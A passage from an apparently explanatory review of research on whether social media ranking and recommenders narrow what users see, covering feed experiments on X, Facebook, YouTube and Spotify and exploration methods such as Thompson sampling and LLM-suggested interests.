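Suppose the topics are football, elections and taxes. The algorithm infers that Ana wants them in the proportions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), but the accounts she follows supply them in the proportions (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). If ρ is 0.25, football makes up 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 of her feed, and the other topics make up 0.35 each. Her feed is almost even, and more even than either of its sources.

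Now take Ella, whose inferred preferences are the same as Ana's. The accounts she follows also post mainly about football, and supply (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The entropies of their feeds are as follows:

| Algorithm's share, ρ | Ana: contacts rarely post about football | Ella: contacts mostly post about football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

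Ana's entropy peaks at a ρ of about 0.29 and returns to its starting level at about 0.63, while Ella's falls from the start. Wang and Chang show that entropy is a concave function of ρ, so it can rise and then fall as the algorithm's share grows, but it can't fall and then rise. Concavity doesn't guarantee that it will rise at all. A small share for the algorithm raises Ana's entropy because it supplies a topic that her contacts neglect, but it supplies no such topic for Ella.

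Wang and Chang's simulation linked each of 18,076 users at random to about 180 others, so contacts had no special tendency to share interests, and most users were probably more like Ana. Average entropy followed the curve described earlier, peaking near ρ = 0.12 and returning to its starting level near 0.35. Diversity was most evenly distributed among users when ρ was near 0.10, and above 0.27 it was less even than with no algorithm. Wang and Chang expect the best value of ρ to shift if contacts share interests. Ella's example suggests that it would shift downwards, and for some people to zero.

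The simulated users also reshare differently from real ones. Each sees ten posts per round and reshares each post with a probability of 1%, whatever its topic. The algorithm nevertheless treats a reshare as a sign of what the user wants, and moves its estimate of the user's interests 20% of the way towards the topics reshared in that round. If the estimate starts evenly spread over 21 topics, a single reshared post about taxes raises that topic's share from about 5% to 24%. Some of the narrowing at high values of ρ therefore comes from the algorithm giving too much weight to random reshares. Real users choose what to reshare, which could reduce the narrowing if they like many topics and their reshares keep correcting the estimate, or worsen it if they like only one and their reshares reinforce the estimate.

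Wang and Chang then fitted the model to their Twitter data from 2014 to 2018. The best-fitting value of ρ rose from 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked timeline, and reached 0.50 in 2018. They conclude that ranking supplied a growing share of what users saw but stayed in the range where it increases average diversity. By 2018, ρ had also passed about 0.35, the point above which ranking makes diversity more unequal. This fits the rise in the Gini coefficient between 2017 and 2018, although inequality was still much lower in 2018 than in 2014.

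The fit is weaker evidence than it might seem. Wang and Chang fixed ρ at 0 for 2014 and 2015 instead of estimating it. For each later year, they adjusted two parameters, ρ and the resharing rate, to match two statistics, the average entropy and the Gini coefficient, so a reasonable match is not very surprising.

The 2016 presidential election may also have changed which topics people retweeted. People retweeted far more in 2018 than in 2014, which, as explained earlier, could account for much or all of the rise in measured entropy.

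Their fitted model supports the same conclusion. For people who retweet as much as these users did in 2018, a ρ of about 0.5 gives roughly the same average diversity as no algorithm. So even if the fitted value is right, ranking explains little of the difference between 2014 and 2018, and the increase in retweeting is a more likely cause.

Wang and Chang acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the ranked timeline from the effects of the election or the growth in activity. Sampling the same number of retweets from each user in each year would control for differences in activity. Ruling out the election would require comparing two otherwise similar groups using the platform at the same time, one with a ranked feed and one without.

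## How much narrowing experiments on real platforms have found

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared ranked and chronological feeds in use at the same time, which Wang and Chang could not do. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, when Twitter was becoming X. Users could already choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They paid people to stay on one feed or the other.

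### What ranking changed on X

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched feeds and others stayed on the same one. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

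Some participants (784 at the start and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account. Each person supplied both feeds, so differences in taste between people can't explain the contrast between the feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
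| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjusting for differences between people and between the two surveys, Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from traditional news organisations was 15.5 percentage points lower in the ranked feed, while the share from political activists was 5.9 points higher and the share of conservative posts was 2.9 points higher.

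The ranked feed was narrower than the chronological feed by type of account, but slightly wider by political side. The entropy of the pooled mix of account types fell from 1.33 in the chronological feed to 1.24 in the ranked one. This counts official accounts and accounts of all other types, which each made up about 5% of both feeds. Conservative posts made up 31% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 34% in the ranked one, which is closer to an even split, so the entropy rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

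Ranking increased Democrats' exposure to the other side but slightly reduced the share of liberal posts shown to Republicans and Independents, whom Gauthier and colleagues grouped together. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for the combined group. Under either feed, most of the political posts partisans saw still came from their own side.

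The posts in the ranked feed were also much more popular, with a median of 933 likes against 40 in the chronological feed. A feed that favours popular posts probably shows many people the same ones, which would lower aggregate diversity. But likes don't measure how much people's feeds overlap, and some of those likes must have come from the ranking itself.

More posts from the other side may not be what people who worry about filter bubbles want. Epstein and colleagues' audit of X found that the ranked feed amplified posts that clashed with users' values, and Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that Democrats were more affected. This fits the rise in conservative posts in Democrats' feeds. A Democrat who sees an insulting conservative post gains cross-group exposure but probably learns little from it. The feed may have changed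 since the audit. After it came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had cut such posts by an order of magnitude, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026).

### Follows that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues also looked at whom people followed by the end of the experiment. Among users who started on the chronological feed, the rate of following conservative accounts was 8.0% for those who stayed on it and 11.7% for those who moved to the ranked feed, a difference of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). This estimate comes from only 556 people because many participants did not share their account names.

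The paper describes this figure as the chance of following any conservative account. But with so few people, a yes-or-no measure would give a wider interval, from roughly −1 to 9 points, so the figure may instead be the average share of followed accounts that were conservative. Either way, ranking changed which accounts people followed, an effect that comparing two feeds on a single day would miss.

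Switching the ranking off had no matching effect. Among 1,831 people who started on the ranked feed, those who stayed on it and those who moved to the chronological feed differed by 0.2 points in how much they followed conservative accounts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

One explanation is that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed. Suppose Ana follows ten accounts that post equally often, two of them about football, so her chronological feed is 20% football. She moves to a ranked feed that is 50% football, and over the next few months follows six more football accounts it shows her. Eight of her sixteen accounts are now about football, so if a researcher switches off the ranking, her chronological feed is also 50% football. The researcher finds no difference between the two feeds, although ranking has raised football from 20% to 50% of what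 Ana sees.

Something like this seems to have happened on X. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had stayed on the chronological one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 points higher in the first group's feeds, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5. The sample was small because it included only people who had started on the chronological feed and ran the extension at the end. But the result suggests that the feed comparison in the table above understates the effect ranking had had by then, because about three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment began.

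Political opinions followed the same pattern. People who switched to the ranked feed shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy and current events, while people who switched away from it showed no detectable change. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also have had different effects because the two groups of users differed. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and those who had chosen it were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees. A cleaner test would assign new users, who have no history with either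 feed, to one or the other from their first day.

### Ranking and clicks on Facebook

A platform's own records allow much larger studies than a survey firm can run, though often without random assignment. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) covers 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and 226,000 news stories over six months from July 2014. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, classed each story as liberal, neutral or conservative by the politics of the people who shared it, and called a story cross-cutting for users on the opposite side.

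If people had received stories from random users, about 45% of the stories liberals received and 40% of those conservatives received would have been cross-cutting. Among the stories their friends shared, 24% were cross-cutting for liberals and 35% for conservatives. Ranking then lowered the chance of seeing a cross-cutting story relative to a like-minded one by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Users' own clicks lowered it by a further 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives.

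The last four figures are relative reductions, so the change in what people saw was smaller in percentage points. Among the stories friends shared, an 8% reduction lowers the cross-cutting share for liberals from 24% to about 22.5%, and a 5% reduction lowers it for conservatives from 35% to about 34%. The journal's summary of the paper says that ranking removed roughly 15% of cross-cutting content and that clicks removed 70%, but the paper reports neither result.

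Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than ranking did. That was clearly true for conservatives, but ranking had a slightly larger effect for liberals. The choice of friends mattered at least as much as either factor for both groups. For liberals, the drop between random users and friends was 21 points.

However, friendships are not wholly a matter of choice, because Facebook suggests friends. Messing later accepted this criticism in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), writing that the earlier paper's conclusion had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations. Clicks and ranking were not independent either, since Facebook ranked stories partly by past clicks.

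The users studied were also unusual. In a follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers reported that people who stated their politics were more often men and logged in more often than other users. The researchers expected these people to be more interested in politics as well. Within the sample, people with weaker political leanings tended to see more content from the other side, so the results may understate how much of that content the average user saw.

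### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta and a group of academics ran a randomised test, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). For three months around that year's US election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left others on the default ranked feeds. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than people with the ranked feed did. On both platforms, they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

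Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes the paper's figures for Facebook. The last row below is the remainder.

| Source of what people saw on Facebook | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Cross-cutting | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Neither | 33.2% | 25.6% |

Ranking raised the share of content from each side and reduced the share from the middle. It made the filter bubble worse by 5.6 points if the measure is the share of like-minded content, but slightly better if the measure is cross-group exposure. Counting only content from the two partisan categories, the other side supplied 28% in both feeds, so the balance between sides hardly changed.

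These figures cover everything people saw, including holiday photos from friends who share their politics. Messing points to the paper's supplementary material, where the ranked feed had less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one. That is hard to reconcile with a political filter bubble, although it may be partly because Facebook ranked political posts low at the time.

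Shares also don't measure how much people see. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by CSMaP, a New York University research centre that took part, reports that the ranked group spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time by about a fifth. If people see posts in proportion to the time they spend, the chronological group saw over a quarter less cross-cutting content in total, because both the share of such content and the time spent fell. Some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube, where the researchers could not see what people watched.

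Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, the experiment switched ranking off, so it can't show what effects ranking had already had. Most participants had presumably built up their friends, Pages and Groups over years of using a ranked feed, and they kept these when ranking was switched off. Facebook's ranking also seems to have changed partway through the experiment. From election day until the following March, users' exposure to trustworthy news rose relative to untrustworthy news, so the ranked feed in the comparison may not have been the usual one.

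Another experiment in the same project shows how far a platform can move these numbers when it tries. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what a group of users saw from like-minded sources directly. The share fell to 36.2%, against 53.7% for the control group. That is about three times the effect of removing the ranking. (A further trial, which removed reshares, belongs with the later discussion of resharing.)

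In an observational study from the same project, González-Bailón and colleagues repeated the 2015 analysis with newer data. Their segregation index is 0 when liberals and conservatives see the same things and 1 when they see nothing in common. Segregation was higher in what the ranked feed showed users than in what they could have seen when the researchers grouped news by website, but not when they grouped it by individual story. Messing argues that the story-level result is better because a site such as YouTube carries both far-left and far-right videos, and grouping them all as "YouTube" makes what users could have seen look more mixed than it was.

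He co-authored the 2015 paper and used to work at Facebook, so he has a stake in the matter, but González-Bailón and colleagues raise the same problem with website data. The average also combines different results. At the story level, segregation rose slightly for news that users and Pages posted and fell for news posted in Groups.

### Automated viewers on YouTube

YouTube is harder to test by switching feeds because people watch many videos from channels they don't subscribe to, so researchers have often used automated accounts instead. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022), these accounts watched a series of videos promoting misinformation and then a series debunking it, while the researchers recorded the recommendations. In some cases they could detect a bubble after 20 videos. Few people watch 20 such videos in a row, so this shows how the system responds to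 a very determined viewer.

Older audits had conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, mainly for right-leaning users. Another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, covered 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos. Audits like these cannot show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

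Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in an experiment published in 2024. They gave several automated accounts the viewing history of the same real person. One account then watched what that person had actually watched next, while the others picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did, and the gap was largest for people who watched a lot of it. By this measure, the recommender had a moderating effect compared with people's own choices. However, recommendations had already helped shape the viewing histories used in the experiment, as they had Ana's list of follows.

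In a 2025 experiment, Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and gave people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted ones had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy over the short test period. Because the researchers created the slant themselves, the experiment is evidence about how a filter bubble affects people, not about whether YouTube produces one.

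### Podcasts on Spotify

The experiments so far mostly measured politics. The best evidence on variety of subject comes from Spotify, where Holtz and colleagues measured how diverse each person's listening was and how much listening differed between people. Their recommender was also a fairly pure case of tuning for accuracy, since its model predicted which podcasts a user would follow.

The experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries for two weeks in April and May 2019. None had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Each saw a row of ten suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. The comparison group got the popularity list described earlier, and the other group got ten podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details.

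Personalisation increased the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%, from 0.077 to 0.099. Among people who streamed at least one, the average entropy of their podcast categories was 11.5% lower, at about 0.55 instead of 0.62. (One of the paper's tables omits the minus sign, but the text describes a fall.) The score for differences between listeners rose by 6.0%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The average listener therefore heard a narrower range of categories, and listeners became less alike, which is the pattern Pariser feared.

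The fall in entropy probably wasn't caused by people new to podcasts. The personalised list persuaded more people to try one, and these hesitant newcomers might sample less widely than keen listeners. But Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy fell by 0.070 among people who would have listened whichever list they saw, almost the same as the overall difference.

The categories are a more serious problem. About a third of podcasts on Spotify had more than one, and Holtz and colleagues split each stream equally among them. Someone who played a single podcast would therefore have an entropy of 0.69 if it was labelled both comedy and true crime, but 0 if it was labelled only comedy. Most users played very few podcasts, so the personalised list could have lowered entropy just by suggesting shows with fewer labels. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect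 this explains.

The effect extended a little beyond the recommendations. Entropy fell by 17.7% for podcasts that people started from the home screen and by 3.3% for those they found elsewhere in the app, such as through search. People also streamed 10.5% more of the podcasts they found elsewhere. The difference between listeners did not change significantly outside the home screen.

This experiment tested personalisation without a feedback loop. Spotify did not update the suggestions during the two weeks, and the row disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast. The narrowing came from a single round of recommendations, and the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would have increased it.

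### When one person's feed depends on another's

Spotify listeners have little effect on one another, but on a social network, what one person sees depends on what others reshare, which depends on their own feeds. The trials on X and Facebook compared individuals assigned to chronological feeds with individuals assigned to ranked ones, while most other people's feeds stayed the same. They did not test what would happen if everybody switched.

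Switching a few users to a chronological feed can have a much smaller effect on what they see than switching the whole network. As an invented example, suppose a post reaches 100 people directly, 2% of those who see it reshare it, and under ranked feeds each reshare brings it to 40 new readers. Each round of resharing reaches 0.8 times as many people as the last, so the post reaches another 400 people through reshares. Suppose also that a chronological feed makes people 25% less likely to notice a reshared post. If a trial switches a handful of users, they will be 25% less likely to come across the post through reshares, because everyone else keeps passing it along as before. If the whole network switches, each reshare reaches only 30 people, each round is 0.6 times the size of the last, and the post reaches 150 people through reshares, about 63% fewer than under ranked feeds.

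The control group can change too. If treated users reshare more varied posts, some of those posts will appear in control users' feeds, and the measured difference will be smaller than the real effect. Both groups' clicks may also train the same recommender. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which a trial avoids such interference experimental isolation. It is hard to achieve on a social network without cutting the connections between users.

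*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates switching every user to a feed that shows only prominent accounts the user had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much those accounts post. In the simulation, political segregation across the whole debate fell consistently. The paper contrasts this with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that switching to a chronological feed did not change polarisation, and concludes that some effects appear only at the level of the system.

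That is plausible, but the outcomes being compared are different. People's dislike of the other party could stay the same while the retweet network becomes less segregated, even without interference. The result also depends on using last month's retweets as a substitute for a list of follows, which leaves out every account that a person follows and reads without retweeting.

Governments may supply a real test. Hutchinson reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* in September 2026 that Australia was going ahead with a plan to make ranked feeds opt-in. If most Australians stayed on the chronological default, the resulting change would include the effects that users have on one another. A comparison would be hard to find, because no similar group of Australians would keep ranked feeds as the default, and those who opted back in to ranked feeds would differ from those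 who didn't.

Researchers could also assign feeds to whole communities instead of individuals, so that most of a person's contacts get the same feed. This captures more of the interference but leaves fewer independent units to compare. It would be difficult to do on X or Facebook without the company's help. Independent researchers can alter what participants see with a browser extension, but only for people who install it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,256 X users over ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

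Researchers have more freedom to experiment on Bluesky, a social network built on a public protocol that lets outside developers run their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that researchers can use these parts to run experiments on a working network without asking the platform for permission, and that others can repeat them. For example, a team could offer two feeds that draw on the same posts, one ranked by predicted likes and the other by both predicted likes and variety. Comparing them would isolate the effect of ranking, which neither the X nor the Facebook experiment could do because their two feeds drew on different posts. The team would also have a record of what its feeds had offered each user.

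*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) uses open data to find nearly identical posts by different Bluesky authors in the same feed at the same moment, and compares their positions. Since the text is nearly the same, a gap in rank must come from something else, such as who wrote the post or how much exposure the author had before.

Interference would also affect experiments on an open platform. Participants would have to choose the experimental feed, they could also look at other feeds, and many of the people they follow would be outside the experiment. Researchers would still need to assign communities, rather than individual users, to learn how a ranking rule changes what spreads between users.

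### Effect sizes by meaning of narrowing

Each effect in the table is the change associated with ranking or personalisation, compared with the baseline in the second column. None of these experiments measured spreading capacity.

| Meaning of narrowing | Platform and baseline | Effect of ranking or personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Spotify, 2019; list of popular podcasts (Holtz and colleagues) | Entropy 11.5% lower among people who listened |
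| Difference between users | Spotify, 2019; same baseline | 6.0% higher, so listeners were less alike |
| Aggregate diversity, by type of account | X, 2023; chronological feed (calculated from Gauthier and colleagues) | Pooled entropy down from 1.33 to 1.24 |
| Cross-group exposure | Facebook, 2014–15; stories friends shared (Bakshy and colleagues) | Relative chance of seeing the other side's stories down 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives |
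| Cross-group exposure | Facebook, 2020; chronological feed (Guess and colleagues) | Cross-cutting share up from 18.7% to 20.7%; like-minded share also up, from 48.1% to 53.7% |
| Cross-group exposure | X, 2023; chronological feed (Gauthier and colleagues) | Conservative share of political posts up from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents |

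## Showing people items the system is unsure about

A platform can keep its ranked feed and widen it by giving some of the space to items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, which researchers call exploration. The alternative, exploitation, is always showing the items with the highest estimated appeal so far. Exploitation alone may not maximise accuracy, because the system can keep overlooking what a user would like most.

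### How the best estimate can hide a better choice

Suppose Ana would click on 30% of the football posts she sees and 50% of the opera posts, but the recommender has to estimate these rates from her clicks. It shows her two posts of each kind. She happens to click on one football post and neither opera post, so it estimates 50% for football and 0% for opera.

A system that always shows the kind with the best estimate now picks football. The football estimate falls towards 30% but stays above opera's 0%, so Ana never sees opera again. Over 1,000 posts, she clicks about 300 times instead of about 500.

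Ana would ignore the first two opera posts a quarter of the time, so the bad start isn't rare. More data doesn't help, because all of it is about football. If the system had overestimated her interest in opera, it would have shown her more opera and corrected the mistake. Underestimates last longer because they stop the system from collecting the data that would correct them.

### Random items and Thompson sampling

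The simplest remedy is to fill a fixed share of the feed at random. If 10% of Ana's posts are a random pick between the two topics, one post in twenty is about opera. She clicks on half of those, and the system's estimate for opera soon overtakes its estimate for football. From then on, 95% of her posts are about opera and she clicks on 49% of all her posts. The other 5% are still about football, however certain the system becomes that she prefers opera. In a catalogue of millions, most random picks would also be far worse than football.

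Methods that account for uncertainty waste less of the feed. They are bandit algorithms, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In Thompson sampling, the system keeps a distribution of plausible click rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each distribution, and shows the option with the highest draw. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, an option with *e* clicks on *n* posts has the distribution Beta(1 + *e*, 1 + *n* − *e*).

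Suppose Ana has clicked on 30 of 100 football posts and neither of 2 opera posts. Football's draws come from Beta(31, 71), and nearly all fall between 20% and 40%. Opera's come from Beta(1, 3), which averages 25% but exceeds 50% one time in eight. Opera's draw is higher than football's about a third of the time, so Ana sees opera again. If she clicks on 50 of the next 100 opera posts, football's draw will be higher less than 1% of the time. If she instead ignores the next 20, opera's draw will be higher less than once in 1,000 times.

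Upper confidence bounds use uncertainty without the random draws. A common version adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to each estimate, where *t* is the total number of posts shown and *n* is the number shown of that kind. Football then scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and opera scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the system shows opera next. Opera's bonus shrinks as the system shows more opera posts.

### New items, users' interests and changed tastes

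A platform may show people items it is unsure about to learn about new items, to learn about a user, or to change what the user likes. One recommendation can do all three, but each affects what spreads through a network differently.

New items need exploration because they have no engagement record. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how ranking models at the image-sharing site Pinterest can rely too heavily on past engagement, so that their predictions are too low for new content and too high for old. Exploration gives a new post its first audience. If some of those people reshare it, the post can reach others who would never have seen it, so exploring new items can widen what spreads.

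Learning about a user mostly improves later predictions. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who would enjoy basketball videos but has never seen one on the platform, so the system has no data on that interest. Once the system finds such an interest, it can go back to recommending what it predicts the person will like, and the feed can become just as narrow around the new interest.

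Changing a user's tastes can affect other people. If Ana grows to love opera, she may reshare arias and follow singers, and her followers will see more opera. Changing tastes is also the most paternalistic of the three aims, because the platform has to decide which tastes are worth encouraging. It is hard to distinguish from learning about a user's existing tastes. If Ana clicks on an opera post after weeks of being shown them, the platform can't tell from the click whether she always liked opera or has just started to.

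None of this raises spreading capacity, as λ1 measures it, unless people also make new connections.

### Google's experiments with new topics

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested exploration on an unnamed Google platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube. Their baseline used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise total reward over a series of recommendations. It picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items, and a separate system ranked them.

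They changed the training goal in two main ways. The first, entropy regularisation, rewarded the system for spreading its choices more evenly over the catalogue. The second multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item from a topic they had not interacted with in the past seven days. If the user disliked the unfamiliar item, the reward stayed at zero.

Chen and colleagues first compared the versions on past data:

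| Training goal | Accuracy (mAP@50) | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| More even choices | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Extra reward for liked new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

Accuracy is measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the user's choices are near the top of a list of 50. Diversity is the chance that two items on the list have different topics. Serendipity is the share of recommended items that the user liked and that came from a topic new to them. Both changes made lists equally diverse, but only the second increased serendipity. It lowered accuracy by 10% on these figures, although the paper's text gives 13.7%.

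In live tests, making choices more even did not significantly raise the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and a strong version slightly lowered it. The extra reward for new topics significantly raised both enjoyment and the number of days users returned. Over that six-week test, users interacted with more topics than the control group did, and the gap widened. A version that rewarded new creators instead of new topics had no clear effect on enjoyment.

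Chen and colleagues then marked the items in each user's history that had been successful surprises. In a two-week test, these markers further increased the number of users who moved from casual use (one to four active days in a fortnight) to the most active group.

They suggest that serendipity, rather than diversity, improves users' long-term experience. The comparison only partly supports this, because the version with more even choices was also less accurate. But accuracy can't explain why the version that rewarded new topics did better with users than the baseline, since it was less accurate. The gap in topics may have widened because users' tastes broadened, or because the system became better at finding interests they already had.

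### Measuring the later benefits

An ordinary live test can miss much of the benefit of exploring new items. If the system discovers a good new video by showing it to the test group, it can then recommend that video to the control group too, and the difference between the groups disappears.

Su, Wang and colleagues at Google note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024) that ordinary tests often find that exploration has a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. To address this, they split the catalogue as well as the users, so that each group of users saw only its own share of the content. This let them examine how exploration affected the catalogue itself.

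Su and colleagues also connected growth in the catalogue to users' long-term experience, because finding an audience for more items doesn't by itself make users better off. That connection may weaken as the catalogue grows, since the next thousand items to find an audience may be worth much less than the average item already there.

Gudmundsson and colleagues accept that exploring more of a catalogue raises engagement, but they object that splitting the catalogue between groups of users is too expensive for a platform with several products and distorts the user's experience by hiding most of the content. At Pinterest, they limited one group of users to content created before the experiment started. They let a comparison group see newer content, but removed an equal amount of content at random to keep the two catalogues the same size. They report that later gains in retention outweighed the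 short-term losses. However, this measures the value of having new content at all, rather than the value of exploring to find it. Pinterest users would presumably miss this year's fashions even if the system had found them without deliberate exploration. The changes at Pinterest contributed to a 350% increase in how often new content appeared to users, but they combined exploration with corrections to the ranking models' bias against new items.

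Mahajan and colleagues separated the losses caused by exploration from the value of the data it produced in a four-week test on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. They used Thompson sampling to choose creators each user had not interacted with, and gave exploratory videos about 6% of the views in two of four groups. They also trained two versions of the recommender on equal amounts of data, but only one version's data included data from exploration. A "strong connection" in the table means repeated engagement with one creator within a set period.

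| | Trained without exploration data | Trained with exploration data |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | Baseline | Engagement +0.28%; no significant change in strong connections |
| Exploratory videos | Engagement −0.53%; strong connections +0.55% | No significant change in engagement; strong connections +3.50% |

If the 0.53% loss came entirely from the 6% of views given to exploration, the exploratory videos were about 9% less engaging than the ones they replaced. The benefit from the data offset about half of the 0.53% loss. The two effects combined did not change engagement significantly, so the net effect could have been a small loss or a small gain.

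Strong connections with creators rose much more when users saw exploratory videos *and* the system learned from the results than when only one of these happened. Showing Ana an unfamiliar creator she likes does little if the recommender can't learn from her response.

### Better guesses about what is unfamiliar

Recent work has concentrated on choosing exploratory items more carefully. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tested this on the video feed of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. Adding random items from categories users had not recently seen increased the number of categories they discovered by 0.12% and reduced views by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant.

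They then used items that the ranking model had scored highly over the past 30 days but had never shown, because others scored higher. They kept only those in unfamiliar categories. Discovered categories rose by 3.47%, a measure of the variety of content shown rose by 8.47%, and users watched 2.62% more videos to the end. Total views did not change significantly.

This method is barely exploration in the strict sense, because it picks items for which the model's estimates are already fairly certain. It widens feeds by showing good candidates that had narrowly missed being recommended, and would not help with a topic like opera in Ana's case, where the estimate itself is too low. "Discovery" is also a generous term, because a category counted as new if the user had not seen it for 15 days. Cooking could therefore count as a discovery for someone who had seen cooking videos before but not in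 that period.

Language models can also guess at users' interests, because they have general knowledge that isn't in the platform's click records. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) divided a Google short-video platform's content into 761 topic clusters. They gave Google's Gemini model two clusters that a user had watched and asked it for a new one. A conventional recommender then picked videos from that cluster. In their example, the model suggests sharks and the ocean for someone who watches videos about buses and tropical fruit. Running the language model for every visit would cost too much, so they stored answers for all 579,121 ordered pairs of clusters in advance.

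In live tests, this system recommended a larger share of unfamiliar topics than the platform's existing exploration systems did, and users liked the recommendations more. Watch time and the number of active users also rose. But the model's suggestions fell mostly into a few clusters unless its training examples covered all 761 clusters evenly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that the same tendency returned when the team trained the model on user feedback. The model learned which words earned high rewards and kept proposing things like cats and the pop group BTS. The team instead had one model generate five times as many suggestions as needed and a second model pick those that users were likely to enjoy. This raised satisfaction but slightly reduced novelty. Training an explorer to please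 users pulls it back towards what is already popular, which is a small version of the conflict in the whole system.

A version by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) lets the language model read a longer viewing history and describe new interests in its own words. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* reports a live test of over 30 days on a Google video platform. Watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03% and the number of topics users engaged with by 0.04%. These increases are statistically significant and worth something to a company with billions of users, but no individual user would notice them.

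Videos from the model's exploratory suggestions got 40.91% fewer views in the feed than videos matching known interests, because the downstream ranking system rarely selected them. When they did appear, users were 13.6% more likely to watch them. That suggests the ranking system underrated unfamiliar videos, although the ones it rejected may well have been worse than the ones it showed. Fan and colleagues found the opposite bias at Taobao, where the model overpredicted clicks by 15% in unfamiliar categories and only 4% in familiar ones. A platform therefore has to check its own ranking model before deciding whether to boost unfamiliar items.

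A language-model system can show people more videos without broadening their interests. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEXT*, used one at Meta to work out what a viewer would want after a given video, which raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. Many of its suggestions are sequels or answers to a question the first video raised, so Ana could see more videos that are all about football.

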